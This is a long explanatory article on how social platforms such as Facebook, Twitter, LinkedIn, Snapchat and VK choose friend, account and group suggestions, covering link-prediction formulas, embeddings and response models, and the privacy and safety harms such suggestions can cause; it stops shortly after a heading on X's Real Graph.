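# Friend, Account and Group Suggestions on Social Platforms: How They Predict Engagement and What Harm They Can Do

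## What people and group suggestions are

Most large social platforms suggest people and groups to their users without being asked. A people suggestion is an account the user could befriend or follow, as in Facebook's People You May Know. A group suggestion is a group or community the user could join. Platforms choose both by predicting which suggestions a user will act on.

Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city opens Facebook. It suggests a former classmate, a colleague's husband and a man whose name she doesn't recognize as friends. Further down, it suggests a group for runners in her district and another for parents at a nearby school. To choose the people, Facebook estimates how likely she is to send each one a friend request and how likely that person is to accept it. Meta's public description of the feature, *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (updated December 2024),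 includes both predictions. A separate system chooses the groups by estimating whether she would join them. Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023) has separate entries for People You May Know, Suggested Groups and the accounts that Instagram suggests.

Platforms base these predictions on the social graph, the network of accounts (nodes) and the friendships or follows between them (links). A Facebook friendship needs the consent of both people. On Twitter, now X, a user can follow someone who never follows back, so the links have a direction. Each account also has a profile, which holds what its owner has entered, such as a name, photograph, age or employer. Engagement means any recorded action that the platform counts as a response, such as a friend request, follow, group join, comment or message. Joining a group counts as engagement whether the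 person joins to get advice or to quarrel with its members.

Platforms also rely on homophily, the tendency of people to form links with others like themselves. In *WTF*, an account of Twitter's suggestion service by the engineers who built it, Gupta, Goel and colleagues (2013) cite homophily as their reason for suggesting accounts that resemble the user. But other signals can matter more than resemblance. A study of follows on the internal network of the technology company HP, summarised in *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017), found that sharing an audience with someone was a stronger reason to follow them than sharing their interests. At VK, a Russian social network, Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov (2026) found in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* that a user's place in the network predicts responses far better than the profile does.

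### From millions of accounts to a row of faces

VK's friendship network has about 194 million active users and 28 billion links. A platform of that size can't carefully compare every user with every other, so it chooses suggestions in stages.

The platform first gathers candidates, which are accounts or groups it might suggest but has not yet ranked. Meta's candidates for People You May Know include friends of the user's friends and people in the same groups. This step rules out most accounts. In an online game with tens of millions of players, the system in *A Large-scale Friend Suggestion Architecture* (2022) retrieves about 1,000 candidates for each player and delivers about 100 of them. *Sparsity-aware neural user behavior modeling in online interaction platforms* (2022) gives smaller figures, about 100 candidates and 10 suggestions.

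A model then scores each candidate by estimating how likely the user is to respond, and the platform lists the highest-scoring candidates first.

Platforms also filter out candidates they consider harmful or ineligible, but they do so at different stages. Meta does it last, removing profiles that may break its Community Standards after it has ranked them. The Vietnamese network ZingMe put a filter near the start. *Exploiting Direct and Indirect Information for Friend Suggestion in ZingMe* (2013) explains that the network dropped anyone who had too few mutual friends with the user before it calculated any scores. The comparison is loose, because ZingMe's filter was meant to find likelier candidates and reduce computation, while Meta's concerns conduct. The order still matters for safety, because if the filter for harmful accounts comes last, a dangerous account that draws many responses will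 already be near the top of the list and will be shown unless the filter recognises it.

The remaining candidates appear in a sidebar, on a page of their own or among the screens shown to a new member. The platform then records what happens. Twitter's software logged the suggested account, its place in the list, the setting in which it appeared and the algorithm that produced it. VK trains its model on similar records, counting a friend addition as a success and everything else as a failure, whether the user scrolled past the suggestion or deliberately hid it. If a woman hides a man because she is afraid of him, the training data therefore contains the same label as if she had never noticed him.

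Engineers use these records to train the next version of the model, and each accepted suggestion adds a link to the network from which the platform draws later candidates. Because of this feedback loop, a platform partly creates the patterns it later measures.

### How suggesting a person differs from suggesting a video

*Recommended Selves* (2026) explains that platforms rank videos and posts mostly by how similar users responded to similar items. Video makers usually publish their work to win viewers. If the viewer is satisfied, the recommendation was good.

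The person suggested as a friend has preferences too. Researchers call a system that has to satisfy both people a reciprocal recommender, and *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2020) counts a recommendation as successful only if both respond positively. The person most users would like to add may have no time for them and may already have hundreds of requests waiting, which is why Meta considers the number of pending requests when it predicts whether someone will accept.

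Follow suggestions lack this check because one person can follow another without their agreement. Gupta and colleagues remarked that suggesting accounts to follow is very close to ordinary item recommendation, except that the item is a user. Suggesting a group that anyone may join is similar, although the existing members have to accept whoever joins.

People also do not choose to be suggested to others. In a 2018 history of People You May Know for Gizmodo, Kashmir Hill reported that Facebook had refused to offer an opt-out, saying that people would not find one useful. Users could dismiss the suggestions they saw, but this did not stop Facebook from suggesting their own accounts to others. Meta described a partial control in 2024. Users who accept friend requests only from friends of friends will appear in People You May Know only to friends of friends.

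A suggestion can reveal something even if nobody accepts it. In 2010 Ellenora Fulk, who lived in Washington State, saw a woman she did not recognise among her suggestions. The woman's profile photo showed her beside a wedding cake with Fulk's estranged husband. Fulk told the authorities, who charged him with bigamy. The same mechanism can also expose secrets that people have every right to keep. Facebook's engineers knew this early on. Their golden rule was "Don't suggest the mistress to the wife", according to a person familiar with the team's work whom Hill does not name.

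An accepted friend suggestion also has a longer effect than a bad video, which is over in a few minutes. The new friend stays in the network, and affects what both people see, until somebody removes the link. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes one of the systems that choose posts for LinkedIn's feed. The system considers only posts that a member's connections have written or interacted with, and that rule alone reduces billions of posts to tens of thousands. In a two-week randomised test at VK, a better ranking model raised friend additions from suggestions by 16% and total time in the content feed by 0.28%. Utushkin and colleagues attribute the extra time to the new friendships, since people with more connections receive more to read.

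### A short history

LinkedIn, the professional network, introduced the feature in 2006. The site had just under 8 million accounts that June, but members were not seeking each other out as fast as executives had expected. One manager, quoted by Davenport and Patil in *Data Scientist*, compared the site to a conference reception where a guest knows nobody, stands in the corner with a drink and probably leaves. Jonathan Goldman, a physicist on the staff, developed algorithms to find likely connections, and LinkedIn displayed the results as advertisements for People You May Know. Their click rate was 30% higher than that of other prompts to visit more pages, according to Hall (2013) in *Data Scientists Want Autonomy, 'to Build Things'*.

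Facebook announced its own version, under the same name, in May 2008, when it had about 100 million members. It said the tool looked at a user's friends, their friends, and information about education and work. Adweek's *Facebook Adds People You Know*, published the day after the launch, predicted that such tools would become standard on every site that hoped to be the centre of a person's social graph. By July 2010, Lars Backstrom, the engineer in charge, said that People You May Know accounted for "a significant chunk of all friending on Facebook".

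Twitter later added its own suggestion service, Who to Follow. Three engineers began work on it in the spring of 2010 and launched it that summer, when people inside and outside the company saw the lack of such a service as a serious gap. By 2013 it was creating millions of links a day. Besides helping Twitter grow, the service was used in its promoted products. *The Who-To-Follow System at Twitter* (Goel, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) discusses the service's effect on revenue as well as its algorithms.

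On every platform, the main business reason for these suggestions was that new users with few links tend to leave. DJ Patil, who led LinkedIn's data team, wrote in an essay for O'Reilly that Facebook had worked out how many connections a new user needed, and how quickly, to stay long-term, and had designed the site to get people there sooner. Adweek's *Facebook Promoting "People You May Know" More* gave the same explanation when Facebook began to put suggestions in the News Feed. Gupta and colleagues added that Twitter had only a short time to help newcomers before they gave up.

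It is less certain how much of this is cause and effect. Backstrom said that "people with more friends use the site more", but an enthusiastic user will both add friends and keep coming back, with or without suggestions. To allow for this, *Online Actions with Offline Impact* (2016) compared users who joined an activity-tracking app's social network with similar users who did not. Retention after a year was 17% higher among those who joined. Matching similar users helps, but joining may itself be a sign of enthusiasm. VK's randomised test is better evidence that extra links increase use, though the gain in reading time was small. Because that test compared two ranking models, it cannot show what would happen to new users on a platform with no suggestions.

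Platforms want to keep new users, and this also affects whom they suggest to them. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) reports that, for suggestions of familiar people, ranking candidates by how active they were on the site worked better than ranking them by how strongly they were connected to the user, apparently with a special effect on newcomers. The suggestion most useful to the platform may therefore be someone the user hardly knows.

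### Benefits and harms

Suggestions help users find old friends, which is slow to do by name on a network with hundreds of millions of members, many of whom share a name. A 2009 trial on Beehive, IBM's internal social network, compared four methods of suggesting colleagues. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) reports that users accepted 59% of the suggestions from the best method, which drew on existing social relationships, and 31% from one that matched people by the content they had written. Those rates are high, though colleagues in one company are an easy case.

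High acceptance can mean that a system suggests people the user already knows, but many users also want to meet new people. In a survey of people who had tried such a service, *Interest-Based vs. Social Person-Recommenders in Social Networking Platforms* (2011) found that only 7.1% had little interest in meeting new people on the platform, while 23.3% rated the suggestions negatively. New contacts probably matter most to people who are isolated where they live, such as a patient with a rare disease or a gay teenager in a small town. For them, one good group may be worth more than a hundred former classmates, but an acceptance rate doesn't measure how much a suggestion is worth to the user.

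*A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques, Bojinov and colleagues, 2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million people over five years. Some versions led members to form more links with distant acquaintances, and others with close contacts. Members made 2 billion new links and took 600,000 new jobs during that time. Most of those jobs may have had nothing to do with the suggestions, but the random variation let the researchers isolate the effect of the links. Links to acquaintances with a moderate number of shared connections increased job mobility more than links to either close contacts or near strangers.

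Critics and regulators have attributed several harms to suggestions. A suggestion can expose a relationship that one of the people involved wanted to keep private. Group suggestions can lead people to join extremist groups they would never have looked for. Suggestions can also direct most new connections to accounts that already have many, which makes other people harder to find. A system that favors similar people can sort users into circles that agree about politics. And a system that ranks suggestions only by how likely users are to respond can introduce a child to an adult who is looking for children, a danger at issue in New Mexico's case against Meta.

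## How candidates are found in the network

To find candidates, a platform starts from the links it already has. Two people who share a friend are more likely to become friends than two people who don't. Network scientists call this triadic closure, because the new link completes a triangle. Large platforms, including Meta, X and LinkedIn, commonly cite shared connections and common interests when they explain their suggestions to the public, according to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026).

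Computer scientists call the underlying problem link prediction. *The Link-Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2007; conference version 2003) defined it as predicting, from a snapshot of a network, which links people will add by a later date. Its methods used only the pattern of links, not anyone's employer, location or interests, although such facts had already influenced who was linked to whom.

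### Scoring a pair of people

Every method gives each unlinked pair a score and ranks the pairs from highest to lowest. The simplest score is the number of mutual friends. If N(x) is the set of x's friends, and vertical bars mean the number of people in a set, then:

score(x, y) = |N(x) ∩ N(y)|

The sign ∩ selects the people who are in both sets. This count favours anyone with a very long friend list, who will share a few friends with almost everybody. Jaccard similarity corrects for that by dividing the count by the number of people who are friends with either x or y:

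score(x, y) = |N(x) ∩ N(y)| / |N(x) ∪ N(y)|

Both scores treat all mutual friends alike. The Adamic–Adar score gives more weight to mutual friends who have few links. Adamic and Adar devised it to judge whether two personal home pages were related, and they gave more weight to a shared feature if few other pages had it. For friendships, the score adds up one term for each mutual friend z:

score(x, y) = Σ 1 / log |N(z)|

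Suppose a platform is comparing two candidates for the same user. Candidate E shares two friends with her, who have 100 and 200 links. Candidate F shares only one, who has 3 links. Counting mutual friends puts E first, by two to one. With natural logarithms, Adamic–Adar gives E 1/log 100 + 1/log 200, or about 0.22 + 0.19 = 0.41. It gives F 1/log 3, or about 0.91, so F wins easily. (Another base for the logarithm would change both scores in the same proportion and leave the order alone.)

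F scores higher because a rare link carries more information. Someone with 200 friends is a mutual friend of 19,900 pairs of people, most of whom will never meet, while someone with three friends is a mutual friend of only three pairs, who may well be family or flatmates. The logarithm keeps this correction mild. The friend with three links counts about five times as much as the friend with 200, so a candidate who shared five friends with 200 links each would still score slightly higher than F.

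Jaccard similarity can also put F first, but it does so because F has a short friend list, regardless of who the mutual friend is. If the user has 50 friends, E has 150 and F has 10, E's score is 2/198 and F's is 1/59.

These three scores are zero for any pair without a mutual friend. The Katz score also counts longer chains of acquaintance. It adds up all the paths between two people and gives less weight to longer ones:

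score(x, y) = Σ βˡ × (number of paths of length l from x to y)

The sum runs over every path length l, and the engineer chooses a small value for β. If β is 0.005, a path of three links counts 1/200 as much as a path of two. Katz then ranks most pairs much as a count of mutual friends would, so E comes first again unless F has a great many longer paths to the user.

Personalised PageRank, which Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg call rooted PageRank, adapts a method of ranking web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at the user's account and keeps moving to a randomly chosen friend of whoever the walker has just reached. At each step there is also a fixed chance, r, that the walker returns to the user. A candidate's score is the share of time that the walker spends at the candidate's account in the long run. Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, give the standard equation,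 which in slightly different notation is:

π = r·e + (1 − r)·πW

π is the list of scores. The list e has a 1 for the user and a 0 for everyone else, and the table W holds the probability of stepping from each account to every other account. Ferrara and colleagues set r at 0.15.

A random walk discounts mutual friends with many links much more heavily than Adamic–Adar does. A walker at the friend with 3 links has a one in three chance of stepping to F. The chances of stepping to E from E's two mutual friends are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. The walker is therefore about 22 times as likely to reach F as E in the first two steps, whereas F's Adamic–Adar score is only a little over twice E's.

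### The test on physicists

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tested these scores on five fields from an online archive of physics papers. They linked any two authors who had published together between 1994 and 1996, then used each method to predict which new pairs would publish together between 1997 and 1999. To keep the test fair, they considered only authors with at least three papers in each period. If a field had 1,150 new collaborations, they took a method's 1,150 highest-scoring pairs and counted how many were right.

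That number is for condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The table shows the results for that field and the candidate that each method ranks first in the example above.

| Method | Preferred candidate | Correct predictions out of 1,150 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | neither | about 2 |
| Mutual friends (shared co-authors) | E | 69 |
| Personalised PageRank | F | 69 |
| Jaccard similarity | F | 71 |
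| Adamic–Adar | F | 92 |
| Katz, counting repeated collaborations | E | 92 |

All the methods did far better than chance, the best ones by a factor of about 54. Adamic–Adar beat the plain count of shared co-authors in four of the five fields, which supports the idea that rare links are more informative. But in astrophysics the plain count did better than every other method, and in condensed matter it was equalled by personalised PageRank, which discounts busy people most steeply. The version of Katz that got 92 right also took account of how often two authors had worked together. Without that information, Katz got about 70 right.

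Even the best methods were usually wrong. In condensed matter, 92 of 1,150 predictions were correct, or 8%. The highest success rate in any field was about 16%, for a variant of Katz that first removed the weakest links. Many collaborations begin for reasons that a network doesn't record, such as a move to another university.

Beating chance by a large factor can also be easy. When Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg repeated the test on authors at two conferences in theoretical computer science, counting shared co-authors beat chance by a factor of only 6. On Citeseer, a database covering many fields, the same method beat chance by a factor of 147. Random guesses did much worse there because most of them paired people from unrelated subjects. On a social platform with users in many countries, almost any sensible rule will beat random guessing by a wide margin.

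The test also showed that a platform could miss many future connections by considering only friends of friends. Between 71% and 83% of the new collaborations were between authors who had no co-author in common. Searching further out is hard, though, because there are many more people to consider and the links between them are weaker evidence of a future connection. Even among pairs who shared a co-author, most did not go on to publish together. In condensed matter, fewer than 4% did.

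Physicists' co-authorships are an imperfect guide to friendships. They also formed without anyone suggesting them, while a platform needs to predict whether a user will accept a candidate it suggests. Utushkin and colleagues draw this distinction for VK. A method may be excellent at predicting friendships that would have formed anyway, but its suggestions would then save users some searching without bringing many new people together.

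### Twitter's random walks

Gupta and colleagues at Twitter built Who to Follow around random walks. A walk looks up the links of one account after another, which is slow if the links are on different machines. Splitting the network so that walks rarely crossed between machines was very difficult because of accounts such as Barack Obama's, which then had more than 28 million followers. The engineers therefore loaded a complete copy of the network into each server's memory and refreshed it about once a day. By August 2012 the network had over 20 billion links between active users. At roughly five bytes a link, it took up about 100 gigabytes, which fitted in a server with 144 gigabytes of memory.

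The system found candidates in these steps:

1. It ran a random walk from the user's account along the links to accounts that people followed, with occasional returns to the start. The 500 or so accounts with the highest scores became the user's "circle of trust".
2. It put those accounts in one column and all the accounts they followed in a second column.
3. It applied SALSA, an algorithm that computer scientists had originally developed for web search. SALSA walks back and forth between the columns, from a member of the circle to an account that this member follows, and from there to another member who follows the same account.
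4. It ranked both columns by the scores from this walk. The second column supplied most of the suggestions. The first supplied users similar to the person receiving them, who could also be worth suggesting.

Suppose a user follows three astronomers. The first walk will probably reach other astronomers, and if many of them follow the same observatory, SALSA will give it a high score. The observatory doesn't have to resemble the user or follow anyone she knows. This suited Twitter, where people mostly followed accounts out of interest in their posts.

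Gupta and colleagues said they were not certain why the method worked so well. Their best explanation was that it fits the circular nature of the problem, in which people tend to follow the accounts that similar people follow, and people are similar if they follow the same accounts. The standard version of Who to Follow blended SALSA's results with those of other algorithms, about 20 in all.

Outsiders can check little of what replaced it. Twitter published source code for its friend suggestions in March 2023, but important parameters and the trained models remained unavailable (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, 2024). The code shows which factors the system considers, but outsiders cannot work out whom it would suggest without the parameters.

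### From walks to embeddings

The network formulas and random walks follow fixed rules and ignore almost everything a platform knows about its users except their links. Newer systems give each account an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar accounts have similar lists. Engineers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is highest when the numbers are in the same proportions. The platform then picks as candidates the accounts whose embeddings are closest to the user's. Two people can have similar embeddings without any mutual friends, so this search can find candidates that counting mutual friends would miss.

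Many platforms now compute these embeddings with a graph neural network. Each account starts with numbers that describe it, such as its age group and how many friends it has. The first layer combines each account's numbers with those of its friends. The second layer does the same with the results, so each account's embedding also reflects its friends' friends. During training, the software adjusts how it combines the numbers until the embeddings of linked accounts are closer together than those of unlinked ones.

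Snapchat's researchers published one such model, GraFRank, in 2021. *Sparsity-aware neural user behavior modeling in online interaction platforms* explains that they trained one version to retrieve candidates and another to rank them. The retrieval version learned to tell friends from random accounts, and the ranking version learned from harder comparisons. Using two models worked far better than training one model on both kinds of example.

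Snapchat used to find friend candidates mainly by tracing links, for example to friends of friends. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's move to embeddings, which now supply more candidates than any other source. One version of Snapchat's network has about 900 million accounts and 16.8 billion links. Processing all of it, from preparing the data to producing the embeddings, takes 11 to 12 hours. The table lists some of the changes Snapchat launched and the improvements it measured online.

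| Change | Reported improvements |
|---|---|
| First search by embeddings | 10%, 11.6%, 7% |
| Counting only links between users who had recently interacted | 8.9%, 5.8%, 10.8% |
| Letting the model weight some friends more than others | 6.5%, 2.92% |
| Searching from the embeddings of the user's friends | 10.2%, 13.9% |

Zhao and colleagues list the kinds of measure they used, including new friends made, new friends who went on to message each other, and savings in computing costs, but they don't match each of these figures to a measure. Some results apply only to certain regions. The figures support the general conclusion that embeddings improved the system, but it would be wrong to read the first row as a 10% rise in friendships.

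In the second row, the engineers improved the suggestions by discarding data. An old friendship between people who no longer talk is weak evidence of whom either of them would add today. Zhao and colleagues concluded that choosing which links to count can matter more than improving the model. The third change develops the idea behind Adamic–Adar, which also gives some friends more weight than others. Adamic–Adar sets those weights by a fixed rule, whereas Snapchat's model learns them from data.

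The last row concerns where the search begins. Snapchat first looked for accounts whose embeddings were close to the user's own, but the candidates were too similar to one another and relevant people were missed. It now searches from the embeddings of the user's friends. A woman with friends from school, work and a choir can receive candidates from all three groups, even if a search from her own embedding might have returned people from only one.

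Engineers also have to separate earlier events from later ones, as Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg did with their two periods. If the training data includes friendships that formed after a suggestion appeared, it may reveal whether the user accepted the suggestion. At VK, Utushkin and colleagues found that their model scored an accepted candidate above an unaccepted one about 63% of the time when they hid later friendships during training, compared with 59% when they left them in and 50% expected by chance.

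Embeddings have not replaced the older formulas everywhere. In 2026, VK still used Adamic–Adar as one of its methods for finding candidates, and it uses its graph neural network to rank them.

### When the best match is a different kind of person

Most of these methods look for people who are close to the user in the network or similar in other ways. That works less well when people want someone unlike themselves. *PAIR* (Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer looking for a job on LinkedIn. A search by similarity returns other software engineers, but the engineer clicks on recruiters and hiring managers.

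LinkedIn's Premium Browsemaps panel suggests paying members whose profiles a user might want to visit. Visiting a profile is a smaller step than asking to connect, but finding candidates is much the same problem. LinkedIn first narrows the pool by attributes such as location, industry and seniority, then retrieves about 100 candidates by their embeddings. A separate model picks the four that the user sees, and it can't pick a relevant profile that the retrieval stage left out.

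To make the embeddings reflect what users want, Shangguan and colleagues trained a language model on the text of members' profiles and on records of earlier suggestions. The training moved a user's embedding closer to profiles she had clicked and away from some random profiles and those she had seen but ignored. The system also adds information from the last ten profiles she clicked. An engineer who starts clicking on recruiters' profiles will therefore see more recruiters among her suggestions, even if her profile hasn't changed.

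In a randomised test, the new embeddings raised the click rate by 7.5% and the share of members who kept their Premium subscription by 2.1%. Both groups had the same ranking model, so the difference must come from better retrieval. Shangguan and colleagues acknowledge that the training method has a weakness, because users can only click on people the old system showed them. A recruiter the old system never retrieved can't appear in the records as a success, so the new system may also overlook her.

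Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, has reported gains from similar methods. In *LPS-GNN* (2025), a graph neural network raised the conversion rate of friend suggestions by 8.24% compared with a strong model based on decision trees. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FROG*, argue that friend suggestions in online games should consider more than mutual friends, because players also care about each other's skill and profile pictures. Their model combines such information with the network, and on past data its hit rate was up to 15.82% higher than the next-best method's. These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because each compares a new system with a different old one.

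### Where the methods fail

New users are the most obvious difficulty, because someone with no links has no mutual friends or paths to anyone, and a random walk from her account can't reach other users. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg left new users out of their test, so their modest success rates apply only to people who were already active.

Graph neural networks have a version of the same problem. VK's model learns a representation of each user from the network on a certain date. Until VK retrains the model, someone who joins later has no representation except meaningless numbers that she happens to share with other accounts. The model has little to rely on except her age and gender. With basic profile features alone, it ranked an accepted candidate above an unaccepted one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

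Platforms have several ways to find candidates for users with few or no links. Twitter moved new users to the front of the queue and ran separate algorithms that used their latest follows. An uploaded address book can supply candidates before a user has any links. Text can also help if a new member has written a detailed profile. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which LinkedIn used a language model to find posts for members. Professional interactions rose by 1.17% among members with few connections, while a similar measure rose by only 0.2% across the whole site. The test concerned posts, so it is only indirect evidence that text would help new members find people.

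Snapchat counts only recent interactions, which could leave users who have few links with almost none. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend falling back on weaker links when there are too few strong ones. This is a compromise, since weak links were removed from the main network for good reason.

A suggestion can be unwelcome even when the prediction behind it is correct. A woman who has left a violent husband may still share dozens of friends with him. Every formula in this section would then give him a high score, correctly predicting that the two know each other.

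Rare links can make this worse. Suppose the mutual friend with three links in the earlier example is the user's sponsor at Alcoholics Anonymous, who uses the site only for that group, and F is another member. Adamic–Adar ranks F first because the sponsor has so few links. For the same reason, the suggestion could reveal to each of them something the other had kept private.

A system could learn to avoid some of these suggestions from users who ignore or block someone. Zhao and colleagues say that Snapchat's newer training method makes this possible, but they present it as an opportunity and report no results. A block would still come too late to prevent the first suggestion.

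Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg wrote that security researchers studying terrorist networks could use link prediction to conjecture that two people were working together even though nobody had seen them do so. A platform that suggests friends makes the same kind of inference about its users and then shows them the result.

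## How the response to a suggestion is predicted

Once a platform has found its candidates, it estimates how the user will respond to each one. A woman may have ten friends in common with a neighbour and never send him a request, and if she does send one, he may ignore it. The platform estimates the chance that she will send a request and the chance that he will accept it, using a model trained on how people responded to earlier suggestions.

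### Learning from earlier responses

Each training example describes one suggestion shown to a user. It has a label, which is 1 if the user gave the desired response and 0 if she didn't, and features, which are facts the platform had at that moment about the user and the suggested person, such as how many mutual friends they had. At VK, Utushkin and colleagues trained their model on 1.4 billion examples from three years and tested it on 25 million later ones. For each example, they ignored friendships formed in the preceding half-hour, because the live system might not have received that data in time.

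Logistic regression is one of the simplest ways to turn features into a probability. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose z starts at −3, rises by 0.25 for each mutual friend and rises by another 0.8 if the candidate has used the site this week. A candidate with four mutual friends who has used the site this week has a z of −1.2, which gives a probability of about 0.23. If the candidate hasn't used the site this week, z is −2 and the probability is about 0.12.

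Software finds the weights by adjusting them until the predictions fit the training examples as closely as possible. VK measures the fit by cross-entropy loss. For one example with label y, this is:

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

If the model predicted 0.2 and the user added the candidate, the loss is 1.61. If she did nothing, it is 0.22. If the model predicted 0.01 and she added the candidate, the loss is 4.61, because confident mistakes produce large losses. The average loss is lowest when the predictions match real frequencies, so that users add about one in five of the candidates rated 0.2.

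VK's graph neural network uses the same loss with a more complicated calculation. It gives every user two embeddings (lists of numbers), one for receiving suggestions and one for being suggested, because someone many people want to add may add few people themselves. To score a suggestion, the model multiplies the matching numbers in the recipient's first embedding and the suggested person's second, then adds up the products. VK then passes this score to another model, which combines it with other features and sets the final order.

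The network model ranked accepted candidates above unaccepted ones 63% of the time, compared with 56% for VK's previous model. Ranking candidates by their number of friends did so only 50.5% of the time, so popularity was almost useless for predicting whom a particular user would add. These figures are low partly because the retrieval stage had already removed the unlikely candidates, and it is much harder to predict which of two plausible acquaintances a user will add.

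Modestly accurate predictions can still change behaviour on a large site. In VK's randomised test, friend additions rose by 16% and the number of people who added a suggested friend rose by 11.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from people who would otherwise have added nobody, and the rest from people who added more friends each.

VK periodically retrains the model from scratch. Training takes about 63 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, and computing new embeddings for every user takes another six and a half hours. Like LinkedIn's click records, the new training examples lack responses to people the previous model never showed. Engineers can fill part of this gap by deliberately showing some low-ranked candidates, though most of those suggestions will fail.

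### What Meta predicts for People You May Know

Meta lists seven significant predictions for People You May Know. Three estimate whether the user will send a friend request, and three estimate whether the other person will accept it. Each set has one version for users who have more than 60 friends or use Facebook daily, another for users who have fewer than 60 friends and don't use it daily, and a third for users in the United States. Meta doesn't say why it divides users this way, but those in the first group probably leave more recent behaviour to learn from.

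The seventh prediction is whether the user will send a request and then send more from the same row of suggestions. The table lists some of the signals for each prediction.

| Prediction | Some of the signals |
|---|---|
| Sending, more than 60 friends or daily use | Whether the suggested person uploaded the user's contact details; how many requests that person has declined |
| Sending, fewer than 60 friends and not daily | How many of the user's own requests are pending; how often others open the suggested person's profile |
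| Sending, United States | Mutual friends as a share of all friends; how many of the suggested person's own requests others have accepted |
| Accepting, more than 60 friends or daily use | How recently the suggested person was active; how many requests they have accepted |
| Accepting, fewer than 60 friends and not daily | How many requests the suggested person has pending; how many of their friends react to posts |
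| Accepting, United States | The percentages of incoming requests that the suggested person has accepted and rejected |
| Sending, then sending more | How many days in the last 28 the user was active; how many friends each person has |

The mutual-friend ratio resembles Jaccard similarity. Most of the other signals describe people's habits, so someone who accepts nearly every request and has none pending will get a high acceptance score almost regardless of who sends the request.

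The contact signal describes the relationship between the user and the suggested person. It records whether the suggested person had the user's contact details, though the user may not have his. X's *Account Recommendations* also lists contacts uploaded by other people as one reason for a suggestion.

The seventh prediction estimates whether a suggestion will start a run of requests. This is useful to a company that wants its users to have more links, but it has little to do with whether two people would be good friends. Meta doesn't publish how it combines the seven predictions, so outsiders can't tell how much this one helps a candidate.

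### Being followed back on Instagram

Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, updated in March 2025, describes five predictions about a suggested account, though one could be enough because a user can follow a public account without its owner's agreement. The system predicts whether the user will follow the account, whether she will follow it and see something it posts, and whether she will follow it and then visit its profile. It also predicts whether she will follow it and be followed back, and whether she will follow it, be followed back and see its posts.

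The signals used to predict whether a suggested account will follow the user back include whether it already follows her, and for how long. If it does, the link becomes mutual as soon as she follows it. Existing followers are therefore strong candidates, even those she has noticed and chosen not to follow. She can dismiss such a suggestion or block the account, and Meta uses both as feedback for later suggestions.

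Predicting a follow-back gives Instagram some of the protection that Facebook gets from requiring consent, because Instagram can then favour accounts whose owners are likely to want the link too. If the prediction is wrong, however, the user has still followed someone who would have preferred not to be found.

### Combining two people's answers

A friendship needs a request and an acceptance. If P(send) is the chance that the user sends a request, and P(accept) is the chance that the other person accepts a request once it arrives, the chance of a friendship is:

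P(friendship) = P(send) × P(accept)

Multiplying Meta's predictions together is the natural starting point, although Meta doesn't state that it does this. In an invented example, the same user has three candidate suggestions, A, B and C. The only known risk is a 0.01 chance that showing C leads to serious harm.

| Candidate | P(send) | P(accept) | Product | Chance of serious harm | Product minus 5 × harm |
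|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.072 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A platform that predicted only requests would rank A first, although most people like A would leave the request unanswered. Multiplying the chance of a request by the chance of acceptance moves A to last place and C to first. If the platform then subtracts five times the chance of harm, C drops to last.

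Another way to combine the two chances is the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It favours pairs whose interest is balanced, so it gives A and C 0.24 each but B only 0.15, because the user is much less interested in B than B is likely to be in her. The product is easier to interpret because it is the share of such suggestions that would end in a friendship.

An engagement score leaves out the harm a suggestion can do. A million suggestions like C would lead to about 90,000 friendships and 10,000 cases of serious harm, while a million like B would lead to 72,000 friendships and no such harm. By ranking C first, the platform accepts 10,000 cases of serious harm in exchange for 18,000 more friendships.

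A harm weight of 5 means that the platform counts one serious harm as heavily as five friendships. C ranks first if the weight is below 1.8, second if it is between 1.8 and 3, and last if it is above 3. The weight can't be learned from the training data, because it is a judgement about how bad the harm is. The company makes that judgement, and the people who might be harmed usually don't know it is being made. Many people would think 5 is far too low for an assault. At a weight of 1,000, even a one in 10,000 chance of harm would outweigh C's whole score.

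A sensible weight won't help if the estimate of harm is wrong. Suppose victims report only one case in ten and the model learns from those reports. It will estimate C's risk at 0.001, so the penalty will be only 0.005 and C will stay in first place with a score of 0.085. VK's labels would contain even less information, because they don't separate hidden suggestions from ignored ones.

The friendship estimates need to be right in size as well as in order. If the model predicted twice as many friendships as occur, the order of the products for C, B and A would not change. But the deduction for harm would be too small relative to them, and C would finish second with 0.13, ahead of A with 0.12. A test like VK's, which checks only whether accepted candidates rank above unaccepted ones, would not detect the error.

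Scoring each pair separately also ignores what happens when many users receive the same suggestion. B might accept 90% of requests because she gets two a month. If the platform suggests her to thousands of people, she may stop looking at her requests. Meta's count of pending requests accounts for some of this once requests have built up. *MODE* (2026) studies job markets in which each job seeker receives a ranked list of employers, and it evaluates all the lists together. The lists affect who applies where, and the platform usually aims to maximize the expected number of matches across the whole market. A friend network could use the same aim, but that aim would still count every match as equally good.

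### Real Graph and the weights in X's code

X has published more than most companies about how it predicts interaction between people and weighs good responses against bad ones. Most of this material is about ranking posts.

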